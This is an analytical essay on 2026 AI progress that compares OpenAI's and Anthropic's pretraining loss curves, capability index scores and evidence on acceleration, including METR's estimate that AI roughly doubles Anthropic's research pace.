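Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, outsiders can only estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^−0.1, where C is training compute, an exponent close to those that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers. Reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would then take 5 times the compute if the floor is 0, 14 times if it is 0.3 and 74 times if it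 is 0.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this text or the size of the training runs. The curve could reflect a much larger run, or a large improvement in methods with little extra compute.

Better data is a strong candidate, partly because the test consists of code. Raschka expects developers to keep gaining from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better, even if it predicts medical papers no better. Data also contributed most in the crossed experiment described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), though that experiment was run at a tiny fraction of this scale.

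Architecture could contribute in a way that small experiments miss. Code refers to functions and variables defined far away, so if OpenAI's test gives the model a long context, a design that handles long inputs well would lower the loss more on code than on ordinary web pages.

One doubt about the test is that its loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokeniser divides the text. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 under the old tokeniser, and the plateau after GPT-4 would hide an improvement of about 0.05. This would make early progress look too slow and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed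 tokenisers again.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. Every model is tested on the same text, so a poor choice of files is unlikely to make one model after another look better. Leakage is a more serious possibility, because newer models would predict the held-out code unusually well if OpenAI's own models wrote part of it or if near-copies of it reached the later training data. A second held-out set, drawn from prose or from code that people wrote elsewhere, would test most of these explanations at once.

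### Anthropic's curve and its compute

Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree on loss limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's summary, loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and a developer can shift it by changing the training set-up or the format of the test. A limit could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be riskier.

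The loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes a curve that starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's capability index. That score reflects both a better base model and whatever post-training followed, so it does not separate their effects.

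The two companies' loss curves can be compared by shape but not by height, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Even the shapes can mislead, because a given improvement lowers the loss by different amounts on different kinds of text.

Kaplan also states that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, and public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less, according to 机器之心. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, as saying he had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models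 would be much bigger.

If training compute grew slowly while scores rose quickly, better methods must account for most of the rise. "Algorithmic progress" presumably includes data and reinforcement learning as well as architecture and optimisers, so it is unclear from the statement which of these contributed most. Outsiders would also need to know each model's training compute to check the statement.

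### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's best evidence that loss is not enough comes from models with nearly equal losses. The figures from oaoage use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
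| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI has separately scored o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own index, close to Anthropic's figures.

Such comparisons isolate post-training because developers measure the loss before it begins. The base models of o1 and GPT-4o had the same loss, so o1's 15.5-point lead must come mostly from post-training. The 10-point rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet has the same explanation. The 3-point rise from 3.5 to 3.6 is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1 alone is almost 3 points wide.

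Two such models can differ in more than their reinforcement learning. Some of o1's lead comes from extra compute at the time of use, and Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain from reasoning models to this compute. Developers can also improve the fine-tuning examples or distil a stronger model. Equal loss also does not prove that two models share a base, because the loss is an average over one kind of text. Two base models could tie on OpenAI's code while one was much better at chemistry or Korean.

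AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, in a family tree that the company keeps secret. The equal losses make it more likely that o1 and GPT-4o share a base, which Ho and Berg had to assume for their estimate. The slightly lower loss for o3 could come from some additional pretraining, or the difference could be too small to matter.

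GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher (137 against 127), but it was not a reasoning model. o3, which added reasoning training to a base like GPT-4o's, scored 149. This does not show that reinforcement learning improves scores more than pretraining in general, because the comparison has no model with both a better base and reasoning training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, a lower pretraining loss also led to better results after reinforcement learning, so a better base might add more than 10 points once reasoning training is included.

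### Faster progress since 2024

If post-training drove progress while OpenAI's loss was flat, capability should have grown faster once reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, sped up by 40% from October 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, or more than three and a half years at the slower one.

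The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the fitted break in the index. Each new record score can move the fitted break by months, so the gap is not strong evidence against the explanation, but other causes remain possible.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, and compared how well they predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models. Reasoning models had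 made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data cannot determine how fast progress will be.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that explains the straight line, the acceleration depends on what developers chose to train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a real change of pace.

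The other three measures mostly consist of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. Tasks without a checkable answer may have improved much less. Longer chains of reasoning, more compute at the time of use and more reinforcement learning also arrived within a few months of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the trend how much each contributed.

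### How much of the research AI does

Ordinary changes to data, training method and objective could account for all of these gains, whoever made them. The laboratories' use of AI affects how fast such changes arrive. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to measure that effect, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

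METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index grew 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this gap may exist because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

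METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

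Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Progress may also have sped up by less than output per researcher, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

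The main rival explanation is research compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to try out ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute times the square root of researchers' output. If a laboratory tripled its research compute and AI doubled its researchers' output, progress would be √3 × √2, or about 2.4, times as fast, and compute would account for about 60% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. With fixed compute, the same help from AI would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

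Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That rules out larger final training runs as the cause, but not more experiments, and Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Anthropic also did not let METR assess how it divided its research compute between capabilities and safety. METR's estimate of 80% may be right, but the published evidence is too thin to confirm it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

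Kahn reports that METR could not publish Anthropic's own assessment of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs and how much from better training methods.

The gains do not meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires full autonomy, but they might meet looser ones. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, the faster pace has lasted only about a year, which is too short to show whether each generation of models speeds up the development of the next.
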